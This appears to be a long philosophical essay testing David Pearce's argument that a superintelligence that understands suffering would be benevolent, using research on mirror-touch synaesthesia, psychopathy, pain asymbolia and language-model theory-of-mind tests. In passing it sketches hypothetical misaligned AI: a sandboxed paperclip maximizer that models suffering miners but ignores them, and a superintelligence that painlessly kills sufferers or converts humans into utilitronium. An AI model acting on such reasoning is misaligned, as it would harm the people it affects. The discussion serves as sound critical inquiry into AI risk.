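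The self-other theory is awkward for Pearce, who thinks the condition makes people better at representing each other's points of view. Losing track of whose cheek the finger touched doesn't obviously help anyone understand other people. A paramedic who feels pain in her own leg still has to know that it's the patient's leg that is broken. Pearce might welcome some of the blurring, since he thinks people exaggerate the boundary between selves. But he also wants a mind that understands other people's perspectives better than they do, and such a mind would have to keep track of whose perspective is whose.

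### Shared touch and shared emotion

Pearce's example of the cut fits a related condition, mirror-pain synaesthesia, better than mirror touch. The two don't always go together. Santiesteban, Hales and colleagues (2024) recruited 14 people with mirror touch for *Atypical emotion sharing in individuals with mirror sensory synaesthesia*, and only four also met the criteria for mirror pain. The other ten might feel a touch when they saw you cut yourself, but by those criteria they wouldn't usually feel your pain.

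Even a vivid shared touch can leave out what matters to the other person. Ward and colleagues showed people videos of someone scratching an arm or chest hard. Viewers without mirror touch sometimes felt itchy, while synaesthetes tended to report a touch. The itch presumably bothers the scratcher more than the fingernails do, so the viewers without mirror touch arguably shared more of what the scratcher felt.

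Some synaesthetes also feel touch when they see objects touched, although objects have no point of view to represent. In a 2016 study by Baron-Cohen, Robson and colleagues, *Mirror-Touch Synaesthesia Is Not Associated with Heightened Empathy*, 44 synaesthetes watched hands touch people and then objects such as a fan and a lamp. They rated the touches they felt at 1.48 out of 5 for people and 1.10 for objects, a real but fairly small difference. Ward and colleagues suggest that a synaesthete who watches someone touch a fan may be feeling what the toucher's finger feels. That would explain the result, but Pearce's argument needs the synaesthete to take the perspective of whoever is being touched.

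### The dispute over empathy

The first evidence that mirror-touch synaesthetes are more empathetic came from a study of ten people. Banissy and Ward gave them the Empathy Quotient, a questionnaire that covers cognitive empathy, emotional reactivity (picking up and responding to others' feelings) and social skills. Their total scores were no higher than other people's, but they averaged 17.2 on emotional reactivity, against 13.6 for the comparison group.

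Baron-Cohen and colleagues repeated the comparison with 46 mirror-touch synaesthetes, 36 people who see letters or numbers in colour, and 46 people with no synaesthesia. They found no significant difference in total empathy, cognitive empathy or emotional reactivity. The mirror-touch group scored lower on social skills than the people without synaesthesia (6.5 against 8.2) and was no better at recognising emotions from photographs of faces or eyes.

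They also found that 41 (30%) of the 135 mirror-touch synaesthetes they first recruited reported an autism diagnosis. Some volunteers came from a database for autism research, so this is weak evidence of how often the conditions occur together in the population. But Pearce uses mirror touch as a model of perfect empathy and autism as a model of mind-blindness, and the fact that one person can have both weakens that contrast.

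Ward and colleagues then tested people with their new screening tool. Synaesthetes reported more emotional empathy and were better at reading facial expressions, but their scores on other measures of empathy were normal to low. So the two sides agree that synaesthetes aren't better at understanding people in general, but disagree about whether they have more emotional empathy and read facial expressions better.

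The 2007 result might be due to chance. The questionnaire had three parts, so there was roughly a one in seven chance that at least one would show a significant difference by luck. A later study found the same pattern, which makes chance a less likely explanation, though Ward and Banissy worked on both studies.

The method of diagnosis might explain the 2016 result, because Baron-Cohen and colleagues mostly relied on people's own reports that they had mirror touch. Out of 1,000 students, about 100 would say yes to a single question and about 16 would pass the laboratory test. If those 100 volunteered as synaesthetes, at most 16 of them would pass the test, and a real advantage of 3.6 points on emotional reactivity would shrink to an average of about 0.6. The actual group probably had a higher proportion who would pass, since some volunteers came through synaesthesia associations and researchers'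 lists, and everyone who completed the video test reported at least some mirror touch. Recruitment through the autism database is a weaker explanation of the empathy scores, because the researchers removed people with other diagnoses before comparing the groups.

Both sides also used a self-report questionnaire. One of its statements was "I can tune into how someone else feels rapidly and intuitively", according to Wired-Gov's *'Super empaths' with rare condition can feel your pain*, an announcement of Ward and colleagues' findings. Someone who regularly feels other people's touches has an obvious reason to agree with that statement, whether or not she is right about what they feel.

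Santiesteban and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using videos. They asked 20 people with mirror touch, mirror pain or both, and 34 people with neither, to watch speakers describe upsetting or ordinary events. The viewers rated how upset each speaker was, and how upset they themselves were, from 0 to 10. For the upsetting stories, the synaesthetes' two ratings were about one point apart, while the other viewers' were nearly three points apart.

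The speakers had also rated their own feelings, and the synaesthetes were no better at judging them. Nor were the synaesthetes' own feelings significantly closer to what the speakers reported. An example in the paper shows how a listener can seem to share more of a speaker's emotion without feeling more. Suppose a speaker's distress is 8. One listener judges it to be 8 and feels 5, while another judges it to be 6 and also feels 5. The second listener has the smaller gap between her two ratings, but she feels no more than the first and has understood the speaker less well. So synaesthetes may feel what they think another person feels, but this is useful to that person only if the synaesthete has guessed right.

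### From feeling to helping

The best evidence for Pearce comes from an experiment that tested whether women would give up money to reduce another person's pain. In *Neural mechanisms of costly helping in the general population and mirror-pain synesthetes*, Ioumpa, Gallo and colleagues (2024) told the women that they were watching another volunteer receive electric shocks or slaps from a belt. The videos were actually recordings of an accomplice. On each of 60 trials, the viewer had six credits and could spend some to weaken the next shock or slap, at one credit per point on a ten-point pain scale. Afterwards she received a tenth of the money she had kept.

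The 13 women who said they had mirror pain gave 3.32 credits per trial on average, and the 18 others gave 1.94. Over the session, this cost each woman in the first group about €20 and each in the second about €12. The first video in each trial averaged 4 on the pain scale, where 1 meant a simple touch, so the women with mirror pain gave roughly enough, on average, to remove the pain entirely. They also raised their donations more steeply as the pain got worse. They scored no differently from the other women on a standard empathy questionnaire, so it would not have predicted their generosity.

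That is a large difference, but the researchers formed the groups by asking the women about mirror pain at the end of the experiment, when each knew how generous she had been. A woman who had just spent money to spare a stranger pain may have been readier to say that she feels other people's pain. When the researchers instead grouped most of the same women by their answers to a questionnaire about pain videos, the difference was in the same direction, but the evidence for it was much weaker.

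*Enhanced self-reported affect and prosocial behaviour without differential physiological responses* (2019), an earlier study by Ioumpa, Graham and colleagues, avoids this problem. It used the touch-interference test to verify 18 synaesthetes, all women. In a money-sharing game, they gave more to a stranger than other women did. The two results aren't fully independent, because seven of the women in the 2024 experiment had taken part in the earlier one as synaesthetes.

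Santiesteban and colleagues also asked their viewers to record a short message to each speaker. After the upsetting stories, synaesthetes used fewer phrases such as "I'm sorry to hear" than other people did. Kind words to a recording are a poor measure of kindness, since they take little effort and help nobody. The researchers think the synaesthetes may have been holding back to protect themselves. In interviews by Martin and colleagues (2017), people with mirror touch described avoiding others for this reason. One said that around someone with very strong emotions, "I am unable to keep the volume down actively enough".

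Psychologists call this kind of reaction personal distress. A person who feels it is upset by another's suffering and wants to end her own discomfort, whereas empathic concern is a warm feeling directed at the sufferer. Batson and colleagues separated the two in *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981). Women watched what they thought was a live broadcast of a student called Elaine reacting badly to electric shocks, and they could offer to take her place. Some could leave after two of the ten rounds, while others would have to watch them all. The researchers told some of the women that Elaine had values and interests similar to theirs, expecting this to make them care about her.

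Among women who thought Elaine was unlike them, nearly two thirds offered to help if they would otherwise have to keep watching, but fewer than one in five did if they could leave. Most of the women who thought she was like them offered to help in either case. So distress made people help when that was the easiest way to stop feeling bad, while concern made them help even when they could leave.

Participants in Ioumpa and colleagues' pain experiment could not leave, so a woman who felt the slaps herself could get relief only by donating money. Her donations might have come from concern, distress or both. The money-sharing game is better evidence of concern because nobody in it was in pain. A fairer test of Pearce's claim would let synaesthetes leave, as Batson let his volunteers, and count how many stayed.

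Concern for others may not require sharing their pain. Klimecki and colleagues (2014) trained volunteers to share the suffering of people in videos, which made the volunteers feel worse. When the same volunteers were then trained in compassion, a warm wish for the sufferer to be well, their mood recovered. If people can care more about others while feeling less distress themselves, feeling another's pain at full strength may be an inefficient way to make people kinder.

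None of these experiments tested whether synaesthetes can be cruel. Li and colleagues came closer by comparing Chinese students' mirror-touch scores with their answers to two questionnaires about aggression. They found no link. On one questionnaire, completed by 199 students, the correlation was 0.02, where 0 means no relationship. A sample that size would have had about a four in five chance of detecting a modest link of −0.2. Mirror-touch scores correlated weakly with anxiety. Most of these students were not synaesthetes, so the result is stronger evidence against the idea that aggression falls gradually as mirror-touch scores rise than against Pearce's claim about people with the full condition.

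A prison survey of violent offenders would test this more directly. If 1.6% of people have mirror-touch synaesthesia, a sample of 1,000 offenders should include about 16 synaesthetes if the condition makes no difference, and hardly any if Pearce is right.

### The near and the few

Even if shared feeling makes people kinder to whoever is in front of them, the psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that it is a bad guide to helping others. He compares this kind of empathy, called affective empathy, to a spotlight that lights up one person here and now and leaves everyone else in the dark. People feel more for those who are nearby, attractive or like themselves, and nobody can feel a million people's suffering a million times as strongly as one person's.

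One of Bloom's examples is an experiment about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for treatment. About a third of the volunteers who read about her moved her up the list, ahead of children who needed the treatment more. About three quarters did so when the researchers had asked them to imagine how she felt. Bloom would rather people relied on compassion and careful reasoning. The women who helped Elaine did so because she was like them, which suggests that compassion can be biased too, but someone reasoning about a waiting list can at least consider the children they haven't met.

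Mirror touch is even narrower in scope than ordinary empathy, because the tests for it all depend on seeing a body. A synaesthete who signs an order to close a hospital doesn't see anyone get hurt. Mirror touch does seem to extend to strangers, since the Chinese students reported more touch than the British ones even though the woman in the clips was white.

Pearce anticipated much of this. Before discussing mirror touch, he considers making people friendlier with oxytocin, a hormone involved in trust and bonding. He warns that it can make people less friendly to outsiders by strengthening ties within a group. He also worries that people who hadn't taken it would exploit those who had. He doesn't raise the risk of exploitation for synaesthetes, but it seems just as serious for them, because anyone could control a synaesthete by threatening to hurt a stranger in front of her.

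MDMA, or ecstasy, gives people a feeling that Pearce sums up as "I love the world and the world loves me". The effect is brief and the drug may damage brain cells. He thinks chemists could solve both problems, but he doubts that any society would agree to drug everyone from early childhood. He also imagines brain scanners that would let people read each other's minds. He admits that most of us would find this traumatic unless we were permanently on something like MDMA, because so many of our thoughts are ill-natured. This damages the case that shared feeling makes people kinder, since the drug would be keeping them friendly.

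Pearce responds to the problem of bias by arguing that a full-spectrum superintelligence would have "a bias-free generalisation" of human mind-reading, with something like mirror touch extended to all sentient beings. He accepts that today's synaesthetes can do harm, because they are too limited to work out what would be best for everyone, but he says that nobody who feels others' pain as their own can "wantonly" hurt them. This doesn't rule out hurting people for a purpose, as a paperclip maximizer would. People put up with plenty of their own pain to get things they want, so a mind that felt others' pain as its own might still hurt them to reach its goals.

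To be safe, a superintelligence would also need to respond to people it can't perceive, give strangers the same weight as friends, and care more about a thousand injuries than about one. Synaesthetes offer no evidence that shared feeling leads to any of this. A mind that could feel only a limited amount of pain at once would have to count most of the pains in a large group instead of feeling them, which is what Pearce says an unfeeling machine does. He can assume a mind without this limit, but then the evidence from synaesthetes no longer supports his claim. At most, the experiments with money suggest that some people who feel others' pain are more generous.

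Pearce's own programme makes the extrapolation even harder. A mind whose genes ruled out suffering couldn't feel pain as sharp as yours when you cut yourself. It might know about your pain from your brain activity, or feel a slight dip in its own bliss. It might well want to help you, but it would be caring about suffering it didn't share.

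## The psychopath and the hand in the fire: does feeling pain compel concern?

Psychopaths seem to show that someone can understand suffering well and not care about it. In the 2013 debate, a commenter called shminux offered Pearce this counterexample. A psychopath may understand you better than you understand yourself, use that to get what he wants, and not care about your pain. Shminux added that the psychopath might call this an advantage, since he keeps all his intelligence and empathy doesn't get in his way.

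Pearce accepted most of this. He agreed that psychopaths can often predict people better than those people can predict themselves, and said this was one reason humans can build slaughterhouses and death camps. He also agreed that the psychopath knows his victims suffer, unlike Descartes, who in Pearce's telling thought the dogs on the dissecting table were machines that made noises.

In Pearce's view, the psychopath is mistaken about his own place in the world. He has the same egocentric bias that Pearce saw in Jane's choice of a hamburger, but unlike most people he doesn't even partly realise that it is a trick of perspective. In support, Pearce cited the American psychiatric manual, which describes antisocial personality disorder as a lasting pattern of disregard for other people's rights. A commenter called fubarobfusco pointed out that someone who disregards rights has misunderstood the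 world only if rights are part of the world, rather than something a society has set up. Pearce replied that anyone who acts as if he were specially important is deluded, whether or not rights exist.

But people can put themselves first without believing anything false. A man who pushes a woman aside to take the last seat in a lifeboat may know that she wants to live as much as he does. Pearce has to say that this man is also mistaken about the facts, and Pearce comes close to saying so in the 2012 chapter. He calls our failure to grasp other points of view an intellectual failure as well as a moral one, and concludes that by posthuman standards "perhaps we're all quasi-sociopaths".

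### How well does the psychopath represent pain?

Pearce judges minds by what he calls representational adequacy, meaning how fully a mind represents what it is thinking about. Suppose a patient has kidney stones. Her hospital chart reads "pain 9/10", and her sister remembers having kidney stones herself. Both the chart and the memory represent the patient's pain, but Pearce would say the memory represents it better because it preserves something of what the pain feels like. The psychopath's knowledge of his victim's pain is closer to the chart because it captures little of that feeling.

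He also makes the stronger claim that agony comes with the knowledge that it matters, so anyone who supposes that your agony doesn't matter hasn't adequately represented it. He doubts that the sentence "I'm in agony; but the agony doesn't matter" makes sense.

It is hard to tell whether someone's representation of another person's pain is adequate. Suppose a torturer names every emotion on his victim's face, predicts each plea, remembers being burned himself, vividly imagines her burns, and carries on. Pearce would say that the torturer has failed to grasp something about her agony. If the only evidence for this is that he carried on, the claim that understanding compels concern is true by definition. To make it a claim about the world, Pearce needs a measure of adequacy that doesn't depend on how the torturer behaves. One candidate is whether his brain responds to her pain as it does to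 his own, which neuroscientists can measure at least roughly.

A sadist is a harder case for Pearce than someone who is indifferent, because the sadist knows that pain is bad for his victims and enjoys hurting them for that reason. Pearce could answer that the sadist grasps only a little of the pain, that his pleasure outweighs it, and that he would stop if he felt it at full strength. That may be true, but the sadist's restraint would then depend on which of the two feelings was stronger.

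### A suffering mind in a sandbox

Shminux also suggested that an engineer could build a machine with the psychopath's detachment by separating the parts that model people from the part that contains the paperclip goal. Programmers call this sandboxing, which means running a program in a closed environment so that it cannot affect the rest of the system.

Suppose the machine has to predict whether its miners will strike if it stops ventilating the mine. It runs a model of a miner that is detailed enough to choke and panic, and perhaps to suffer. The simulated miner goes on strike on the third day. The machine passes "strike, day three" to its planner, which compares the paperclips lost to a strike with the cost of ventilation. The planner has no access to the choking. Engineers would have good reason to build the machine this way regardless of Pearce's argument, because a model that could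 alter the planner's goals would be a security risk.

Pearce can reply that the machine hasn't understood anything. The model of the miner may include the experience of choking, but the planner doesn't have that experience, just as a prison governor doesn't feel a prisoner's toothache. Shminux expected this reply and was prepared to accept it. The reply is more than wordplay, since Pearce's criteria already required intelligence to belong to a single self. But the planner still gets its forecast. If understanding means letting the miner's panic reach the part of the machine that makes decisions, the machine can make paperclips just as well without understanding.

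Gordon Worley raised a related objection in 2019, in the comments under a reprint of Pearce's *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* on the blog Qualia Computing. He said that people model others with the same machinery they use to model themselves, and that this may be why another person's pain affects us. A superintelligence that modelled people in some other way might lack this kind of empathy. The blog's author, Andrés Gómez Emilsson, answered that such a machine wouldn't count as full-spectrum. He also granted that an unfeeling AI could "take over the world", and said that the argument was no reason to stop worrying about one.

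### What psychopaths can do and what they usually do

Psychologists define psychopathy as a severe personality disorder marked by callousness, lack of remorse and antisocial behaviour. The standard test is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised. A trained interviewer scores each of 20 traits from 0 to 2, and the usual cut-off for psychopathy is a total of 30 out of 40. One of the traits is a callous lack of empathy, so part of any link between a high score and low empathy comes from the test itself.

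The largest review suggests that the common theory that psychopaths lack affective empathy but have normal cognitive empathy is too simple. That theory, which *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* explains and then questions, would fit shminux's example exactly. The review, *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (Campos, Pasion and colleagues, 2022), combined 477 records covering 142,692 people. Samples with more psychopathy scored 0.40 standard deviations lower on affective empathy and 0.22 lower on cognitive empathy. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in those samples still has more affective empathy than about 34% of the comparison group, and more cognitive empathy than about 41%.

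Burghart and Mier (2022), in *No feelings for me, no feelings for you*, also found that both kinds of empathy were lower with higher psychopathy. They combined 72 articles with 15,016 participants, most of whom came from the general population. Psychopathy correlated at −0.29 with concern for others, at −0.22 with perspective-taking, and at 0.16 with difficulty identifying one's own feelings. The last result slightly supports Pearce's view. If he is right that we understand feelings by having them, people who have trouble identifying their own have less basis for understanding other people's.

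However, Burghart and Mier used a questionnaire that asks people how much they tend to take others' perspectives. Someone who is good at it but rarely does it would get a low score. Tests of skill give different results. In *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits*, people with more psychopathic traits rated their own cognitive empathy much lower, with a correlation of −0.55 after allowing for age and gender. When they had to identify emotions, the correlation was close to zero, at −0.04. On the affective part of the same test, it was −0.35. *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy* reports no significant link between prisoners' psychopathy scores and how well they read emotions from photographs of eyes.

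Naming an emotion is a fairly easy test, and psychopaths may do worse at harder ones. Burghart and Mier describe an experiment in which Dolan and Fullam told offenders stories about somebody committing a faux pas. Those with psychopathy were as good as the comparison group at spotting the blunder and understanding the situation, but worse at understanding how it made people feel. In *Cold hearts and dark minds*, Shukla and Upadhyay (2025) reviewed 14 studies of people outside clinics. They called the evidence on cognitive empathy contradictory, but found a much clearer negative link between psychopathy and affective empathy (−0.35).

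Campos and colleagues also looked at antisocial behaviour separately from psychopathy and found the reverse pattern. Antisocial groups were 0.43 standard deviations lower on cognitive empathy but only 0.11 lower on affective empathy. Pearce could welcome the first figure, because it links harming people with failing to understand them. The second is awkward for him, because these people shared others' feelings about as much as anyone does, yet still behaved badly.

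### Empathy on request

The most interesting experiment for Pearce's argument took place in Groningen in the Netherlands, where the prison system agreed to transport 18 offenders with psychopathy to a brain scanner. Medical Xpress' *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy* (2013) describes how Harma Meffert and her colleagues showed the offenders and a comparison group short films of one hand touching another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. They first told participants to watch as they would a favourite film, then showed the clips again and asked them to try to feel what one of the actors was feeling. Finally, they did similar things to the participants' own hands, including slapping them, to find out which parts of each person's brain responded to being touched.

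When the offenders simply watched, those parts of their brains responded less than other people's. When the researchers asked them to empathise, the difference almost disappeared. Meffert's colleague Valeria Gazzola concluded that psychopathy may be less an inability to empathise than "a reduced propensity to empathize".

*Reduced Multivoxel Pattern Similarity of Vicarious Neural Pain Responses in Psychopathy* describes a similar result in 21 people from the general public. They felt painful pressure and then watched a stranger feel it on live video. The two patterns of brain activity were less alike in people with more psychopathic traits, in part of the insula, a region involved in feeling pain and disgust. The researchers didn't find this after prompting people to empathise, although with so few participants they could easily have missed it.

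The same gap appears in tasks that don't involve pain. *Rational, emotional, or both?* summarises experiments in which people with many psychopathic traits take somebody else's perspective about as well as others do when the task requires it, but considerably less well when it doesn't. Drayton and colleagues (2018), for example, showed prisoners a figure standing in a room with dots on the walls. Most people are slower to count the dots they can see if the figure can see a different number, because they can't help noticing its point of view. The more psychopathic prisoners slowed down less.

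Other scans are less consistent with this. For *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking* (2013), researchers scanned 121 prisoners. According to Medical News Today, the prisoners saw pictures of accidents, such as a finger caught in a door, and imagined them happening either to themselves or to somebody else. When they imagined somebody else, those with more of the interpersonal and emotional traits of psychopathy showed less response in the insula and the amygdala, so deliberate effort didn't remove the difference. Among the most psychopathic, higher scores on these traits also predicted a stronger response in the ventral striatum, which is active when people get rewards. Some of them may have enjoyed the thought, but that region responds to other things too. *Brain Basis of Psychopathy in Criminal Offenders and General Population* reports that violent scenes produced more activity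 in psychopathic offenders' insulas than in other people's, with no instruction to empathise.

A scan also can't show that anybody felt anything. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls the usual reading of Meffert's result "somewhat speculative" for this reason. Shane and Groat (2018), in *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy*, noted that the offenders in such studies might have been thinking harder about the other person's pain without sharing it. They asked 67 people on probation or parole to look at unpleasant pictures and either watch naturally or try to strengthen or weaken their own emotions. The 15 with psychopathy scores of 30 or more had weaker brain responses than the others when they just watched, but could raise them on request, and their ratings of their own emotions roughly matched the scans. This suggests they can feel more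 when they try, but it doesn't show whether they were feeling it for the people in the pictures.

So Pearce is partly right about psychopaths. Much of the time they don't seem to represent other people's pain the way most people do, and this may be one reason they hurt people. But if Meffert is right, at least some of them can represent it and usually don't. This is a problem for Pearce's account of superintelligence, because the 2012 chapter requires "the cognitive capacity" to grasp every first-person perspective, and Meffert's offenders may have that capacity for the people in front of them. To rule out a superintelligent psychopath, Pearce would have to require that the mind always use its capacity, even when it would rather not.

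The Groningen study didn't test whether the offenders became kinder while they were empathising. Researchers could find out by adapting the experiment in which women paid to weaken a stranger's next shock or slap, giving offenders the same choice after asking half of them to empathise. If empathising raised both their brain responses and their payments, Pearce would have his first good evidence from psychopaths. Shminux's counterexample would be much stronger if only the brain responses rose.

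### The hand in the fire

Pearce also argues from pain itself that understanding compels concern. If your hand is in the fire, he writes, you pull it out without first having to solve the philosophical problem of how what is the case can imply what ought to be, because the experience already contains the thought "I-ought-not-to-be-in-this-dreadful-state". By extension, he suggests, a full-spectrum superintelligence might perform "some sort of metaphorical hand-withdrawal" for all the suffering it could reach.

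In steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Agony contains a demand that it should stop.
2. A full-spectrum superintelligence grasps every agony as the sufferer does.
3. So it is subject to every such demand.
4. So it acts to end all agony, wherever it can.

Pulling your hand out of a fire isn't an ideal example, because it's a reflex. The spinal cord starts to move the hand before you feel any pain, so the movement can't be a response to how bad the pain feels. A better example for Pearce would be holding the burned hand under a cold tap for ten minutes because it hurts.

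People can also refuse the demand. In a Roman legend, Gaius Mucius Scaevola put his right hand into a fire in front of an enemy king and kept it there to show how little Romans cared about pain. If he felt what anyone else would, the agony gave him a reason to move his hand, but he had a stronger reason not to. Pearce can accept that a demand may be real and still be outweighed, but then the last step of his argument doesn't follow from the third.

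### Pain that doesn't bother people

Some people with brain damage feel pain but don't seem to mind it. They have pain asymbolia, a rare condition that Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described in Vienna in the 1920s. When a doctor pricks or pinches these patients, they say that it hurts but don't pull away. *Asymbolia for Pain* (Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda, 1988) describes six of them, some of whom smiled or laughed during the tests. People on morphine sometimes say, similarly, that their pain is still there but no longer bothers them.

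If these patients feel ordinary pain and don't care, the first step of Pearce's argument is false. Philosophers disagree about whether they do.

Nikola Grahek, in *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* (2001), argued that asymbolia separates the components of pain. Patients can tell where the pain is and what kind it is, but they don't find it unpleasant. Pearce can easily accept this, because he is talking about agony, which is unpleasant by definition. He would say that these patients' pain has lost its hedonic tone. But on Grahek's account, someone can experience much of what makes up pain first-hand and get no "ought" from it. A machine with the same kind of experience might be able to describe a burn in detail and still not be moved to pull your hand from the fire.

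In *What Pain Asymbolia Really Shows* (2015), Colin Klein argues that people with pain asymbolia feel normal pain but have stopped caring about their bodies. His best evidence is that they also fail to react to threats, such as a blow aimed at the face. A blow that hasn't landed doesn't hurt, so a missing part of pain can't explain why they don't duck. If Klein is right, pain motivates people only because they already care what happens to them. A superintelligence could then copy your pain exactly without copying your attachment to your body, and the copied pain wouldn't motivate it.

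David Bain's *Pains That Don't Hurt* (2014) combines the two accounts. Bain agrees with Klein that the patients no longer care about their bodies, but he thinks this changes the pain itself. In his view, ordinary pain presents an injury as bad for you. To someone who doesn't care about their body, nothing that happens to it seems bad, so the pain stops being unpleasant.

On Bain's view, nobody could feel the full unpleasantness of pain and be indifferent to it, which is what Pearce wants. But Pearce expects a mind to care as a result of discovering what agony is like, whereas on Bain's account it would have to care about a body before an injury to that body could hurt. If the same holds for feeling someone else's pain, a machine that didn't already care about you could never feel your pain as you do, however closely it studied you, so it would lack full-spectrum understanding.

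The evidence from asymbolia is thin because there are few patients and doctors have tested them only with fairly mild pain, so nobody knows what they would do in a fire. Pearce's claim about agony might be true even if a pinprick can hurt without mattering to the patient. He doesn't discuss asymbolia in the 2012 chapter, though it is about as close as medicine comes to a real example of the sentence he thinks makes no sense.

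### From my pain to everybody's

Even if agony always demands relief, your agony demands relief only for you. Pearce recognizes that inferring concern for everyone from this would commit the fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what is true of each part is true of the whole. Each person seeks their own happiness, but it doesn't follow that each person seeks everyone's, and Pearce gives Genghis Khan as an example of someone who didn't.

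His answer is that a full-spectrum superintelligence would grasp all perspectives "impartially", free of bias towards itself or its own kind. But grasping perspectives accurately and giving them equal weight are different things. Let s be how much each being suffers, and let k be how much the mind cares about that being. The mind then tries to make this total as small as possible:

$$\sum_i k_i\, s_i$$

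Perfect understanding would give the mind the right value of s for everyone, but it wouldn't determine what any k should be. Suppose the mind has one dose of painkiller, and s is 3 for its own pain and 8 for a stranger's. If it sets k at 1 for itself and a quarter for the stranger, its own pain counts for 3 and the stranger's for 2, so it takes the dose even though it knows the stranger is suffering more.

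Pearce would probably say that it has. In his view, a weight of a quarter means that the mind perceives an 8 as a 2, much as a distant mountain looks smaller than a nearby house. Some human selfishness may work like this. But a mother can rescue her own child before two strangers' children while judging correctly how painfully each of the three would burn.

His deeper argument is the one he used against Jane, that no lasting self ties people to their own futures. Gómez Emilsson made the same argument in his reply to Worley. He wrote that a full-spectrum superintelligence would not believe that each of us is a separate subject who persists through life, so if it was rational, it would aim at the well-being of all sentience. But someone who stops believing in a lasting self could equally decide to care less about future pain, including their own. The argument requires only that people give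 equal weight to their future selves and to strangers, and they could do that by giving no weight to either.

If the mind literally felt every pain, it would want to end them all for the same reason that you want to pull your hand out of a fire. But pulling your hand out leaves the fire burning. Similarly, a mind that felt your agony could get relief by curing you or by ceasing to feel what you feel, and the second would often be easier. Many of the volunteers who watched Elaine get electric shocks took that way out when they could. Pearce can reply that the mind would remember you were still suffering and go back to help. But it would then be acting on what it knew about you after its own pain had gone, so the urge to end that pain would no longer explain why it helped.

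Giving everyone's pain equal weight still leaves open how to trade intensity against numbers. If a pinprick counts for a thousandth of a unit, a trillion pinpricks add up to a billion units, and a simple sum would rank them as worse than any torture that came to less. Pearce mentions that people might reasonably judge the torture of a single vastly sentient being to be worse, but he leaves the right trade-off undecided. Feeling all the pain involved wouldn't settle it, since each agony only makes whoever feels it want it to stop.

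So the argument needs impartiality as an extra premise. Many moral philosophers accept impartiality on other grounds, and Pearce may be right to accept it. A superintelligence might accept it too, but not just because it feels what everybody feels.

### Friendly to whom?

If feeling pain compels concern, and that concern extends equally to everyone, as Pearce argues, the resulting mind would care about all sentient beings but would not especially favor humans. In his 2020 chapter, Pearce defines "friendly" AI as AI that is friendly to sentience, and he thinks "human-friendly" superintelligence may one day sound as odd as "cannibal-friendly" superintelligence. He notes that a factory-farmed pig is at least as sentient as a toddler who can't yet talk, and asks whether a mind that felt what the pig feels would judge us any more kindly than we judge people who kill children.

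The hand-in-the-fire example supports ending pain more directly than it supports creating pleasure. Pearce concedes that moving from happiness to greater happiness lacks the urgency of abolishing suffering. But a mind whose only goal was to end suffering could achieve it by painlessly killing everyone who suffers. Pearce takes this seriously as a human danger. He thinks idealists are more likely to wipe out humanity than people who hate it are, and he has in mind compassionate people with a talent for bioweapons or AI who want above all to prevent suffering. In the 2020 chapter he adds that a universe containing only paperclips, where nobody suffers, would count as friendly to sentience under some systems of value. He cites David Benatar, a philosopher who argues that coming into existence is always a harm.

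If the mind also wanted to create as much pleasure as possible, it would have a different reason to get rid of us. Human bodies spend most of their energy on things other than bliss, so the mind could create more bliss by rearranging our atoms into utilitronium. Pearce acknowledges that most people would find this outcome thoroughly unfriendly, since it eliminates every existing form of life. He replies that the objection depends on ordinary beliefs about personal identity, which he thinks are metaphysically shaky. The same doubt about lasting selves was supposed to make the mind impartial, by removing any special reason to favour itself over us. It also leaves the mind little reason to keep us when it could use our atoms for something happier.

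Pearce would prefer his gentler plan of rewriting the genes that set mood. It would leave most tastes and attachments alone, so a person who loved Mozart would still love Mozart. He recommends this partly because people with very different moral views could agree to it, and he suggests that converting the cosmos into utilitronium might be able to wait. But a superintelligence that wanted to maximise pleasure would need a reason to delay, because every contented Mozart lover would be using material that could hold far more bliss as utilitronium.

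## Language models: mind-reading without known feeling

Pearce wrote his chapter ten years before ChatGPT, when the best-known AI was Watson, a computer that had won a television quiz show. He expected computers to keep improving at formal reasoning, the sixth of his criteria, but doubted that they would do well on the other five. In particular, he thought they would predict people badly, so people could outwit them.

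Pearce calls natural language "a pre-eminently social phenomenon" and thinks people who have trouble understanding other people's intentions also have trouble with words. If so, a machine that doesn't understand minds should be poor at conversation.

Pearce hedged these doubts by saying it was "probably safest to be agnostic" about whether robots would ever match human mind-reading in most "open-field" (unscripted) settings. He made no firm prediction for language models to refute, but they do test the reasoning behind his doubts. Nobody knows for certain whether they feel anything, but Pearce is confident that they don't, so he can't attribute their successes to hidden feelings.

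### What a character wrongly believes

Psychologists often begin tests of mind-reading with false beliefs, as in the story of Sally and her marble. In another version, a woman finds a closed bag labelled "chocolate" that is full of popcorn. Someone who can separate her beliefs from the facts will say that she expects chocolate.

The classic stories appear many times in language models' training data, so Michal Kosinski used 40 new ones in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024). A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote them by hand, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). Each task had eight versions. The character was mistaken in one and correct in three, and the other four repeated these with the details reversed. A model had to get all eight right to solve the task. A model that guessed at random between two answers for each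 version would solve about one task in 256, and one that always answered that the character was mistaken would solve none.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as a six-year-old. GPT-3.5 solved 20%. An earlier draft of the same research had put GPT-3.5 at 93%, the level of a nine-year-old, but its looser scoring didn't require the model to get the matching stories right as well. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) still gives the 93% figure.

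### "He believes that she hopes"

Each verb in Pearce's chains of belief and desire adds what psychologists call an order. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* describes tests in which models beat children aged seven to ten on first-order false beliefs but did less well on second-order ones.

Street and colleagues tested theory of mind up to the sixth order in *LLMs Achieve Adult Human Performance on Higher-Order Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024). They wrote seven short stories about social situations and asked models and adults whether statements about the characters were true. GPT-4 judged 93% of the sixth-order statements correctly and the adults 82%, but there were only 14 such statements, so the difference is one or two answers. Still, Pearce had given five or six nested levels as an example of how demanding mind-reading gets, and a model with no known feelings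 did at least as well as people.

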